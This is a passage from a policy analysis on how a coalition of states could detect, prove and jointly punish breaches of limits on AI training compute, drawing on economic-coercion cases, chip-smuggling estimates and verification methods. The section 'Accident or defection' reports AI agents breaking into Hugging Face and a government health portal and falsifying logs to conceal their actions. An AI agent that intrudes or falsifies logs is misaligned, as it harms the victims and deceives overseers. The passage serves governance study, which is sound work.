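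### Four disputes since 2021

| | Lithuania, from 2021 | Japan, from November 2025 | Rare earths, 2025 | Greenland, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | China: rename Taiwan's office in Vilnius | China: retract a remark about defending Taiwan | China: ease American tariffs and export controls | United States: hand over Greenland |
| Pressure | Blocked goods; pressure on firms using Lithuanian parts | Travel warning, seafood ban, limits on dual-use exports | Export licences required for buyers everywhere | Threat of tariffs on eight countries |
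| What allies did openly | EU complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO); American and Taiwanese credit | American statements and a joint bomber flight | Mineral agreements and a G7 plan for new mines | Troops, a joint statement and talk of EU countermeasures |
| How fast | About eight weeks to file the complaint | Six days for a statement, nearly four weeks for the flight | Eleven days to three weeks after the October controls | Troops beforehand; statement the next day |
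| Outcome | Name kept, but Lithuania later sought better relations | No retraction by late February 2026 | Both sides suspended their newest measures for a year | Tariff threat dropped after four days |

Lithuania let Taiwan open a "Taiwanese Representative Office" in 2021. Most countries name such offices after Taipei, to avoid implying that Taiwan is a state. Lithuania's exports to China then fell by 91 per cent, according to *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics*, testimony to the US Congress by Victor Cha, a political scientist at Georgetown University. China had bought only about 1 per cent of Lithuania's exports, so the direct loss was small. But China also pressed European firms not to use Lithuanian components, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*. German companies with factories in Lithuania urged the Lithuanian government to repair relations,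 so some of the pressure came from within the EU.

Foreign backing may have helped Lithuania hold out. Taiwan announced a $1 billion credit fund, and the American export credit bank offered up to $600 million to finance Lithuania's purchases from the United States. But Lithuania also sold little to China and relied on Washington for protection against Russia, so it might have held out anyway. China may have cared more about deterring other countries than about making Lithuania back down. No other EU state had given Taiwan's office the same name by the end of 2025, and Lithuania's president called the name a mistake within two months of the opening. The EU suspended its WTO complaint in January 2024 without a ruling.

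China's dispute with Japan began on 7 November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Such a threat is the legal condition for Japan to fight alongside an ally. American officials promised support within a week of China's warning against travel to Japan, but President Trump said much less. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he had advised Takaichi not to provoke Beijing over Taiwan, though Japan's government denied it. This gave China some reason to doubt how strongly Washington would support Japan.

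Takaichi may have held firm for domestic reasons, because a retraction would have angered her supporters, and her party won a landslide election in February 2026. Japan had also prepared for this kind of pressure. *Managing the Challenges of the Global Economy Without Breaking It* (Katada, 2026) describes how Japan found new suppliers and recycled more after China restricted its rare-earth exports in 2010. In four years Japan cut its reliance on Chinese rare earths from over 90 per cent to between 50 and 60 per cent. China also kept some of its most damaging options in reserve.

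Rare earths are metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and electronics, and China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. Within two months, several carmakers had to pause production. A licensing system can divide buyers without any announcement, because each company wants its own licence and has a reason to stay quiet until it gets one.

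On 9 October China extended the controls to five more metals and to foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign-made chips. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later, he and Xi agreed that China would suspend the October controls for a year. The United States lowered a tariff and suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies.

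China may have paused because of the tariff threat, the American concessions or the fear that customers would invest in mines elsewhere. The allies' plans probably mattered less, since mines and refineries take years to build. The allies benefited from a bargain that Washington had negotiated without them. But it left the April licences in place, and the EU was still negotiating over rare-earth licences a year later.

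In the fourth dispute, the United States applied the pressure. On 5 January 2026 Trump claimed that the United States "needs" Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, for security. The leaders of six European countries objected, according to SWP (2026), a German research institute. Several countries then sent small groups of soldiers to Greenland. On 17 January Trump threatened tariffs of 10 per cent from 1 February, rising to 25 per cent by June, unless Denmark surrendered the island, according to Invezz's *What is EU's anti-coercion instrument, and can it stop Trump on Greenland?* (2026).

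Trump's Greenland tariff threat covered Denmark, Sweden, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Britain and Norway (Qoshe, *Trump’s Greenland tariffs spark calls for unprecedented EU ‘bazooka’ countermeasure*, 2026). Ma, in *The EU could fire a never-before-used ‘trade bazooka’* (2026), describes it as aimed at allies sending troops. So Denmark's supporters faced the same penalty as Denmark, while the 21 EU members not targeted had a reason to stay out of the dispute.

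The eight countries issued a joint statement the next day. The French and German finance ministers said they would not give in to economic blackmail, Euronews (2026) reported. EU governments were more hesitant about using the bloc's strongest trade weapon and wanted to try diplomacy first, according to Euronews' *EU holds back trade ‘bazooka’ as it seeks diplomatic solution* (2026). On 21 January, most of the 27 were still sceptical about using it, the Associated Press (2026) reported. That day, Trump dropped the tariff threat after announcing the outline of an agreement with NATO's secretary general.

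The EU had a more believable threat ready. It had suspended tariffs on €93 billion of American goods the previous August, and they were due to start automatically in early February unless it extended the suspension. But American share prices had also fallen sharply on 20 January, some Republicans in Congress objected to the threats, and the outline agreement let Trump claim progress. The few dozen soldiers could not have defended Greenland. They may have made it politically harder for Trump to use force, but they also helped determine which countries he threatened.

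Open support did not prevent the pressure in any of these disputes, and most of the support came only after the pressure had begun. Lithuania, Japan and Denmark held out at first, but disputes become famous partly because the target resists. Cha mentions quieter cases, such as China restricting imports of Norwegian salmon, after which the country's leaders refused to meet the Dalai Lama. He and his co-authors collected more than 600 cases of Chinese pressure on states, companies and individuals for a 2026 book, according to Georgetown University's *China's Weaponization of Trade*. Researchers would need a collection like this to estimate how often targets give in.

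### Collective resilience

*Collective Resilience* (Cha, 2023) proposed that states under Chinese pressure should promise to retaliate together if China acts against any one of them, by withholding goods that China buys mostly from them. In his testimony, Cha counted 18 countries that China had targeted. They sell China more than $46 billion of goods for which they supply over 70 per cent of its imports, including more than $12 billion of goods for which they supply over 90 per cent.

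Small states might fear that China would single them out as the weakest members, so Cha would begin with the G7 and Australia. This group supplies almost 400 goods above the 70 per cent threshold, worth more than $37 billion in 2022, and almost 160 above the 90 per cent threshold, worth $7.5 billion.

The $46 billion is less than 2 per cent of what China spends on imported goods, so the strength of the threat depends on how hard the items are to replace. China needs Japanese silver powder to make solar panels, for example, but could do without American grass seed for football pitches. Cha's percentages are shares of China's imports, so they leave out any of the same goods that Chinese factories already make. He accepts that China could replace some imports itself, though at significant cost.

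This leverage may also be shrinking. The United States, the EU and Japan accounted for 73 per cent of the value of China's trade dependencies in 2001 and 35 per cent in 2022, according to NSPC, a policy centre at the University of Virginia (2026).

Under Cha's plan, retaliation would begin when China coerced any member. Katada objects that China rarely announces its coercion, so members would struggle to agree on what counts. They might disagree about whether a customs delay was a penalty or ordinary paperwork. She also argues that companies would find ways around the restrictions unless they cooperated fully, and that retaliation could escalate. She prefers to reduce dependence by finding more suppliers and trading partners.

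Companies that sell the withheld goods would bear the plan's first costs, through lost sales. Drezner quotes Cha's suggestion that larger members could create a shared compensation fund and offer alternative markets to members that China penalises. Drezner expects China to test any such coalition at least once, so its members would have to be ready to bear these costs. He also cites the political scientist Mark Haas, who argues that opposition to communism united CoCom's members, whereas governments in Asia now have no comparable shared cause.

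A compute coalition could withhold goods that are much harder to replace, such as lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. But it would also need to withhold these goods to punish a forbidden training run, so the partners would have to reserve some of them for protecting their smallest member or find a different penalty.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

China's treatment of Lithuania was the immediate reason the EU adopted its Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2023. The instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), covers cases in which a foreign state uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a decision. The European Parliament's *MEPs adopt new trade tool to defend EU from economic blackmail* explains that the WTO's dispute system cannot deal with such coercion unless it also breaks WTO rules.

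| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | European Commission | Normally up to 4 months |
| Find that it is coercion | Council of the EU, by qualified majority | Normally 8 to 10 weeks |
| Negotiate, then choose countermeasures if talks fail | Commission, with a vote by national representatives | Usually up to 6 months |
| Apply the countermeasures | Commission | Usually within 3 months of adopting them |

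If each step took the longest time normally allowed, the EU's process would last about 15 months. Trump's first Greenland tariffs were due 15 days after he announced them, and the imagined training run takes 87 days. The EU can move faster, and in justified cases it can apply countermeasures without first warning the other state. But if that state has only threatened a measure, the EU's response cannot take effect until the state carries out the threat.

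An EU finding of coercion needs a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. It can pass without the support of the most exposed member, unlike EU sanctions, which need unanimity. A rival could still block it by winning over 13 governments, or as few as four if they represented more than 35 per cent of the population. If the finding passes, national representatives vote on the countermeasures. If they reach no opinion, the Commission has to amend its plan or take it to an appeal committee.

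The countermeasures can include tariffs, limits on imports and exports, and exclusion from public contracts, financial markets or investment in the EU. They must be proportionate and not exceed the injury to the EU. If the compute coalition adopted the same limit and the rival's mineral embargo did damage of 5, the partners could impose a penalty of up to about 5. That penalty would not deter a rival that valued the forbidden run at 10 and expected the embargo to break up the coalition.

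Companies across the EU would bear the cost of countermeasures, but the regulation creates no fund for the state under pressure. Officials must consider whether a measure could relieve the companies affected, and the EU can ask the coercing state to repair the damage. Until that state does so, the companies or their own government have to cover the losses. In 2022, the Commission allowed Lithuania to spend up to €130 million of its own money helping companies that had lost business with China.

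The EU has never used the instrument. It came close after Trump's April 2025 tariffs, according to the German Marshall Fund, but settled that dispute through an agreement at Turnberry in Scotland. According to the Commission's guidance, the instrument works best if nobody has to use it. It may have deterred pressure that never became public, but it did not deter Trump from threatening tariffs over Greenland.

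Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, argue that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion but lacks the political will to use it. But the voting rule gives hesitant member states more opportunities to delay a response. In the Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, Schaupp proposes that the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred and member states control only the response.

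The European Commission is preparing another instrument, mainly because of the EU's trade deficit with China. In October 2026 the instrument still had no legal text, trigger or agreed scope, according to The Straits Times' *Why a ‘killer switch’ to tackle Europe’s trade issues with China* (2026). B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026) reported that the Commission would present its proposal on 9 December, and that the instrument would let the Commission restrict market access before finishing an investigation.

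Denar.mk, relaying Politico, reported that a Franco-German plan would let the Commission start countermeasures unless a qualified majority of governments voted to block them. To stop them, a rival would then have to win over at least 15 governments instead of a blocking minority. China has threatened to retaliate over the planned instrument, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026).

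### A group of seven democracies

Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, wants to extend this kind of protection beyond the EU. The Alliance of Democracies' *An Alliance of Middle-Power Democracies Led by a D7* (2026) sets out his proposal for a group of Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Together they produce about 30 per cent of world output. Their "Economic Article 5" would be named after NATO's promise of collective defence.

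A member under pressure would bring its case to a council of the seven, and four votes would confirm that coercion had taken place. The proposal calls this a super-majority, although four is the smallest majority of seven. The others would then supply the goods the member had lost, buy its blocked exports and restrict trade with the coercing state. Their companies and taxpayers would share the cost, but the plan does not set out a common fund or fixed contributions.

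Members would not have to join every response, which would help the group survive disagreements over China. But a rival could try to persuade the larger members to stay out. The EU, the group's largest member, would also have to settle its own position first, so a rival could delay it by winning over some of its 27 governments.

The seven have some influence over AI computing because ASML and the Korean memory makers are based in two of them. But Nvidia and TSMC would be outside the group, and the seven's chip industries would still depend on American software and tools.

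### When the protector applies the pressure

Compensation works best when one partner suffers and the others can afford to help. It works much less well if the rival also protects the whole coalition. In the numerical example, paying 1 each left all five partners with a gain of 2. Suppose the rival also guarantees their security, and each partner expects to lose 3 on average because the rival might weaken that guarantee in revenge. All five would then lose 1 by staying, and moving money among themselves could not fix this because none would have a gain to share.

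Western allies resisting the United States would also lack their usual organiser. Li and Yang studied whether states are safer when their allies have economic leverage over a potential attacker. Between 1870 and 1950, this leverage deterred militarised disputes unconditionally. Between 1951 and 2012, it did so only under certain conditions. Li and Yang attribute the change to less reliable alliances and the need for allies to act together. The conditions were more likely to hold when one important state was at the centre of the alliance network and had leverage over the other allies. The United States usually has that role among Western allies.

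Europe has some economic leverage. American firms sell far more services to the EU than they buy from it, so EU restrictions on services could hurt them badly. But the German Marshall Fund points out that Europe depends on American technology and financial markets and must coordinate with Washington to support Ukraine. The EU also exported €555 billion to the United States in 2025, according to cash.ch's *EU droht Handelsdefizit-Rekord mit China*.

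A wider coalition would have more economic leverage. Emerson (2026), in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, calculates that the EU and the 12 members of the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, account for more than half of America's trade. He suggests that even discussing joint retaliation could restrain Washington. However, much of that trade is with Canada and Mexico, which send most of their exports to the United States and so would be obvious members to single out.

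The United States also has something to lose in a dispute with the allies it protects. It uses bases in their countries, including one in Greenland, and its companies earn money in their markets. Allies can make US threats more harmful to the United States itself without threatening to end the alliance. The Greenland dispute suggests that Washington can back down while the alliance survives, although it does not show that European countermeasures caused it to do so.

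The dispute over Greenland probably united European governments more than a compute rule would, because it concerned a member's territory. If the United States were the sixth state, some partners might decide that a limit on training runs was not worth a quarrel with their protector. The partners could make this less likely by passing modest penalties in advance and letting them start automatically, like the EU's suspended tariffs. Ministers would then not have to vote for each penalty while the United States was threatening to withdraw its protection.

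## Detecting a breach and proving it to partners

Five governments can punish a sixth together only if each believes that the sixth broke the rule. One government's intelligence service may be convinced long before the others are. Sharing its satellite pictures or intercepted messages may reveal how sharp its cameras are or who its informant is, but withholding them means asking the other four to give up sales on its word alone.

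Governments have good reason to hesitate over such requests. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim was false, and came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany whom German intelligence had largely kept away from American interviewers.

In the earlier examples, the partners had a 0.7 chance of detecting the forbidden run. This must be the chance of proof that all of them accept, which may be much lower than the chance that somebody notices. Suppose one partner would notice the run with probability 0.9, but the others would accept its evidence with probability only 0.6. The chance of usable proof is then 0.54. Even if each partner would join the penalty with probability 0.8, the sixth state expects to lose only 0.54 × 16, or about 8.6, which is less than its gain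 of 10, so it breaks the rule.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the inspectors' task into two parts. They have to check that a developer's declarations about its computing are true, and that the developer has left nothing out. An omission could be a secret run on a known cluster or an entire undeclared cluster. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever part the inspectors check less well, so improving checks on the other does little to stop it.

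Baker and his colleagues describe six largely independent ways to fully verify compliance: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite pictures and searches for undeclared sites as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 monitoring and enforcement methods by how soon governments could use them, and found that the methods a treaty would need most were the least developed.

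### Production and sales records

Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so a register could list every chip as it leaves the factory and record each sale until the last owner scraps it. Ansari thinks this would take engineering work but no fundamental research. No coalition keeps such a register yet, so researchers piece together ownership from company accounts and customs data. Even the number of chips sold has to be estimated, because Nvidia doesn't consistently report its sales by type of chip. Epoch AI, a research group, bases its estimates on the company's revenue.

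Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The rest belong to smaller firms or owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

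A million chips would fill ten clusters like the one in the imagined run, but chips scattered among hundreds of owners can't train one large system unless somebody gathers or links them. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch had matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular sites, though its project looked only for large sites.

New chips are easier to track than old ones, which matter less every year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But the same growth makes leaks more serious. If 1 per cent of new computing power went unregistered every year, the unregistered amount added each year would also grow 2.5-fold annually.

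### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling to China shows how sales records fail when buyers are determined. American export controls are not a shared rule, but the false paperwork that smugglers use to evade them would also defeat a register.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling to China. Its central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents, or the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, had been smuggled by the end of 2025. That is about a third of the country's AI computing power. The table compares this figure with earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk.

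| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method.

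Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each seems to handle, which gave about 700,000. The greatest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's central assumption is 25 per cent, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

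The documented cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company in South-East Asia. Fortune (2026) reported that he has pleaded not guilty. In the other, journalists found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could find at Megaspeed's sites. If either allegation proves wrong, the total will fall sharply.

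Trade records provide a partial check. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or roughly half a per cent of the sum alleged in the Supermicro case.

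Some of this ignorance comes from a lack of funding. CNAS (2025) reported that the enforcement budget of BIS, the agency that runs the American controls, had fallen in real terms while its duties grew. A coalition that relied on chip records would need to pay people to check them.

### Where a chip is

A chip can help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded question that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Using servers in several places can narrow down the location. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested.

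Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years, and expects the software version to be ready soon. Some chips already have the security features it needs. But nobody has shown that the method would withstand a government with physical access to the chips and a large budget for deceiving the servers.

Even a correct location does not show who is using a chip. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to *Fortune* (2025). A location check would have shown those chips at the location listed in their paperwork. To identify the users, the partners need the data centre's customer records, which cloud companies already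 keep for billing.

### What satellites and power meters can find

A large data centre gives off a lot of heat, and its cooling equipment is easy to see from above. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that identifies data centres in satellite images. In the available sample it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels.

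The table combines their findings with the chip speed assumed for the imagined run. It also shows a much lower limit of 10^24 operations, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes in a draft treaty.

| Chips at one site | Power | Time to pass 10^26 | Time to pass 10^24 | Visible to satellites? |
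|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 29 days | 7 hours | Yes, and hard to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 290 days | 3 days | Usually, unless concealed |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 8 years | 29 days | Seldom |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 79 years | 290 days | No |

A site too small for satellites to pick out would need years to break a limit of 10^26 on its own, but could break a limit of 10^24 in a month. Each time negotiators lower the limit to keep up with better algorithms, a breach becomes easier to hide. Linking several small sites also makes a breach easier to hide, and developers are getting better at training across distant sites.

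Satellite searches work today and need no permission from the state being watched. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, so intelligence agencies may well do better. But the study looked at sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government concealed it.

Electricity records can point to the same sites. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, whereas most offices and shops use much less after closing. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, and the United States alone has at least 137 large mining sites. Local power companies also hold the records, so the partners would need the sixth state's help to get them.

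### Inspections

Inspectors can visit a site, count the chips, compare serial numbers with a register and read the power meters. Ansari rates these checks as usable today. They also suit a coalition, because inspectors from several countries can sign the same report and no government has to trust another's intelligence.

Inspectors can visit only places they know about, and they see only what is there that day. A host may also stage the site. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the Supermicro defendants allegedly used dummy equipment to pass audits. Checking a random sample of chips against a register would make such staging harder.

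Intelligence and inspection can make up for each other's weaknesses. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant near Qom, which their intelligence services had watched for years. Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the plant a few days earlier, and IAEA inspectors visited it in October. Governments that distrusted American intelligence could then read the inspectors' findings. Russia and China voted for new sanctions on Iran the following June, although the plant was only one of the reasons.

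A compute coalition could use secret information in the same way, to choose which building to inspect without explaining why. If the sixth state refused entry, the partners would have no proof of a forbidden run, but they would all know about the refusal. Baker and colleagues note that agreements can treat refusal itself as a breach, and that nuclear inspectors may presume that a state refusing to cooperate is hiding something.

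### Checking the work that chips have done

An inspector who finds 100,000 chips still has to learn what they were used for. Software can distinguish AI training from other work by measuring how the chips use power, memory and network connections. Ansari cites tests in which such software was right 95 per cent of the time across ten model designs. The users in those tests had no reason to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically measured how well the software performs when users do so deliberately.

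A stronger check is to repeat some of the work. The developer saves copies of its model during training, and the inspectors pick a few of the intervals between copies at random, redo the calculations on chips they trust and compare the results. If the developer had invented a tenth of its record, and every repeat of an invented part exposed the fraud, 20 repeats would catch it 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^20). Some invented parts might pass, however, and researchers are still working on tests to expose them.

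Repeating declared work cannot reveal work that the developer left out. To detect omissions, inspectors can compare the declared total with what the cluster could have done. If a developer declared 9 × 10^25 operations on the cluster that performed the imagined run of 3 × 10^26, its account would leave out 70 per cent of the work. The developer might claim that the chips had been idle, but idle chips draw much less power. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores this idea using the electric current that feeds each chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as raw evidence for later checks. Its method does not cover undeclared sites.

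The most direct evidence would come from a tamper-proof meter inside the chip. Today's chips count their operations, but the owner may be able to alter the count. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips would stop a government, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that better meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to include them. On that schedule, work begun in 2026 would not give inspectors wide coverage before about 2031.

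Developers will also resist any check that exposes their models to foreign inspectors. Baker and his colleagues suggest a small computing centre that both sides guard. The developer's data would go in, and only a brief answer, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out. Five governments could then rely on the same result without seeing the model. The two sides would have to build such centres and let experts try to break into them before anyone could rely on the answer.

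### Whistleblowers

OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for the first Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a forbidden training run, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. For a team of 30, it would be 26 per cent. Governments can choose small, loyal teams, and they will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

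People in a secret programme do not decide independently whether to expose it. The Soviet Union's covert biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for more than 15 years before one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed its scale. The British and American governments first raised his account with Soviet leaders in private. In the Toshiba case, the letter that exposed the sale reached CoCom more than four years after the deal.

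Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, so partners could start them sooner than most other checks. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, rewards, and asylum for those who need it. Rewards give people a reason to invent breaches, so the partners would have to confirm a report by other means before paying. Staff can testify to the purpose of a run, which no sensor records. An engineer may know, for instance, whether a minister ordered it.

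### Why deployment rules are harder to check

Most of these checks rely on large-scale training needing thousands of chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer. A trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, fits on one ordinary storage drive, and two or three servers can run a copy.

The same model can also serve both permitted and forbidden uses. It might summarise maintenance reports in the morning and select targets in the afternoon, on the same chips and with a similar power draw. Software that distinguishes training from everyday use doesn't reveal the purpose of that use. Inspectors would have to read the requests sent to the model, which armed forces are unlikely to share.

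Rules that require an action are easier to verify than rules that forbid one. A developer can prove that it ran a particular safety test before releasing a model. An army could likewise keep sealed records showing that an officer approved each strike, but the records would cover only the strikes it chose to record. Partners might suspect that the army had removed the approval step if its drones fired within a second of finding a target. If the drones took ten seconds, partners could not tell whether a machine or a hurried officer had made the decision.

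Battlefield evidence also comes after the harm, and it rarely establishes what role an AI system played. A coalition could instead penalise states that lack approval records or refuse to let inspectors examine a weapon's software.

### False alarms

Suppose the partners monitor 500 large computing sites, of which 2 per cent, or ten, are breaking the rule. They use a check that catches 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 490 sites. It will produce nine true alarms and about 25 false ones, so only about 27 per cent of flagged sites are breaking the rule. Because most sites obey the rule, even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones.

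If the partners apply a second, independent check with the same error rates to the flagged sites, it will confirm about eight of the nine true alarms and only about one of the 25 false ones. About 87 per cent of the sites that fail both checks are in breach. But requiring both checks means the partners miss two of the ten breaches instead of one.

The improvement depends on the two checks producing different errors. A cryptocurrency mine could look like a training run in both power records and heat images. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 12 false alarms would remain, and only 40 per cent of the sites flagged twice would involve a real breach. Staff interviews would be a better second check on power data than another energy measurement.

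False alarms are especially troublesome for states with many data centres. A state that ran 100 sites and obeyed the rule at all of them would still have a 99 per cent chance of at least one false alarm from the first check. If the partners imposed penalties on the basis of that check alone, the state would be almost as likely to be punished if it complied as if it cheated, so the threat of penalties would do little to deter cheating. With two independent checks, the chance of a false alarm falls to 22 per cent.

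Baker and colleagues would have inspectors respond to an alarm by first asking for an explanation, then focusing on the suspicious site and, if doubts remained, asking for more intrusive access. The error rates here are invented, and the partners would need real ones to decide how many checks to require. Ansari found no published study of how often power data wrongly suggests AI training.

### Accident or defection

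Proof that a breach occurred does not show who intended it. In 2026, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and falsified logs to conceal what they were doing. Australian authorities later attributed a breach of a government portal for health data to an OpenAI agent.

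An intrusion on that scale, with falsified logs, could have looked to the victim much like a deliberate operation. A foreign government investigating it might have had only the traces on the victim's servers, some of which were false.

A company may also need time to recognise its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have had to decide how to respond before anyone in Washington knew that an American company was involved.

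Tracing an attack to a company's agents does not make the company's government responsible. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private group's conduct generally counts as the state's own if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. A government may also be at fault for failing to restrain a company it knew was dangerous, but that is a different accusation and would justify a milder penalty.

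Baker and colleagues propose judging whether a government is complicit in a breach by whether it reports it. Host governments would have to report breaches on their territory, which the proposal assumes they can detect sooner than foreign inspectors. A government would shift the blame to a company by reporting it, but would attract suspicion itself if it stayed silent. For this to work, governments first need their own companies to tell them about breaches. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that the US and China would both need domestic rules on reporting serious incidents before they could use their new channel for such warnings.

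Suppose the partners see a 20 per cent chance that the sixth state ordered an intrusion. They think a government would report an accident within two days 80 per cent of the time, and an attack it had ordered 30 per cent of the time, as cover. A prompt report lowers their suspicion to about 9 per cent. Silence raises it to 47 per cent, which is a strong reason to investigate but a weak basis for a joint penalty. Silence may be even weaker evidence, because a government can't report what the company has not yet discovered.

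Intent should be easier to judge after a breach of a compute rule, because a training run takes time. The imagined cluster performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day, so an engineer who stopped the run a day late would exceed the limit by 3.5 per cent. Reaching 3 × 10^26 would take 58 days past the limit, with somebody paying for the power throughout. The company might still have hidden the run from its government. The partners could test that by asking the government to stop the run, admit inspectors and hand over the records, and seeing how quickly it complied.

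## Deciding and carrying out a joint response

Once the five partners have proof that the sixth state broke the limit, they still have to impose a penalty. They need to agree in advance who can start the process, who rules on the evidence, how many votes a penalty needs and how it ends. If they leave any of these steps undecided, the sixth state can use that gap to stall the response.

In a hypothetical timetable, the run passes the limit on day 29 and finishes on day 87, so coalition members would have 58 days after the breach to act before it finishes.

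| Step | What happens | Day of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Inspectors report a probable breach | 31 |
| Finding | The sixth state explains itself, inspectors visit the site and a technical panel reports | 31 to 41 |
| Vote | Ministers of the five partners decide | 43 |
| Penalty | Chip sales stop and cloud companies close the project's accounts | 44 |
| Review | Ministers look again at the evidence and the penalty's effects | Every 30 days |
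| Relief | Sales resume once inspectors confirm that the state has met the agreed conditions | No fixed day |

On this timetable, the penalty starts halfway through the run. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument can take about 15 months, long enough for five such runs.

### How many votes a penalty should need

Suppose each of the five partners votes independently and has a 0.8 probability of supporting the penalty after a real breach. If the penalty needs all five votes, it passes about 33 per cent of the time. If it needs four, it passes about 74 per cent.

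Requiring fewer partners to agree also makes it easier to punish a state that did nothing wrong. Suppose each partner has a 0.2 probability of believing a false accusation.

| Votes needed | Penalty passes after a real breach | Penalty passes after a false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 33% | 0.03% |
| Four | 74% | 0.7% |
| Three | 94% | 6% |
| One | Over 99.9% | 67% |

Requiring four votes instead of five more than doubles the chance of punishing a real breach and adds very little risk for an innocent state. Requiring only three adds another 20 percentage points, but about one false accusation in 17 then leads to a penalty. The last column is probably too optimistic, because the partners would all read the same inspectors' report. If the report contained an error that none of them could spot, all five might vote for the penalty.

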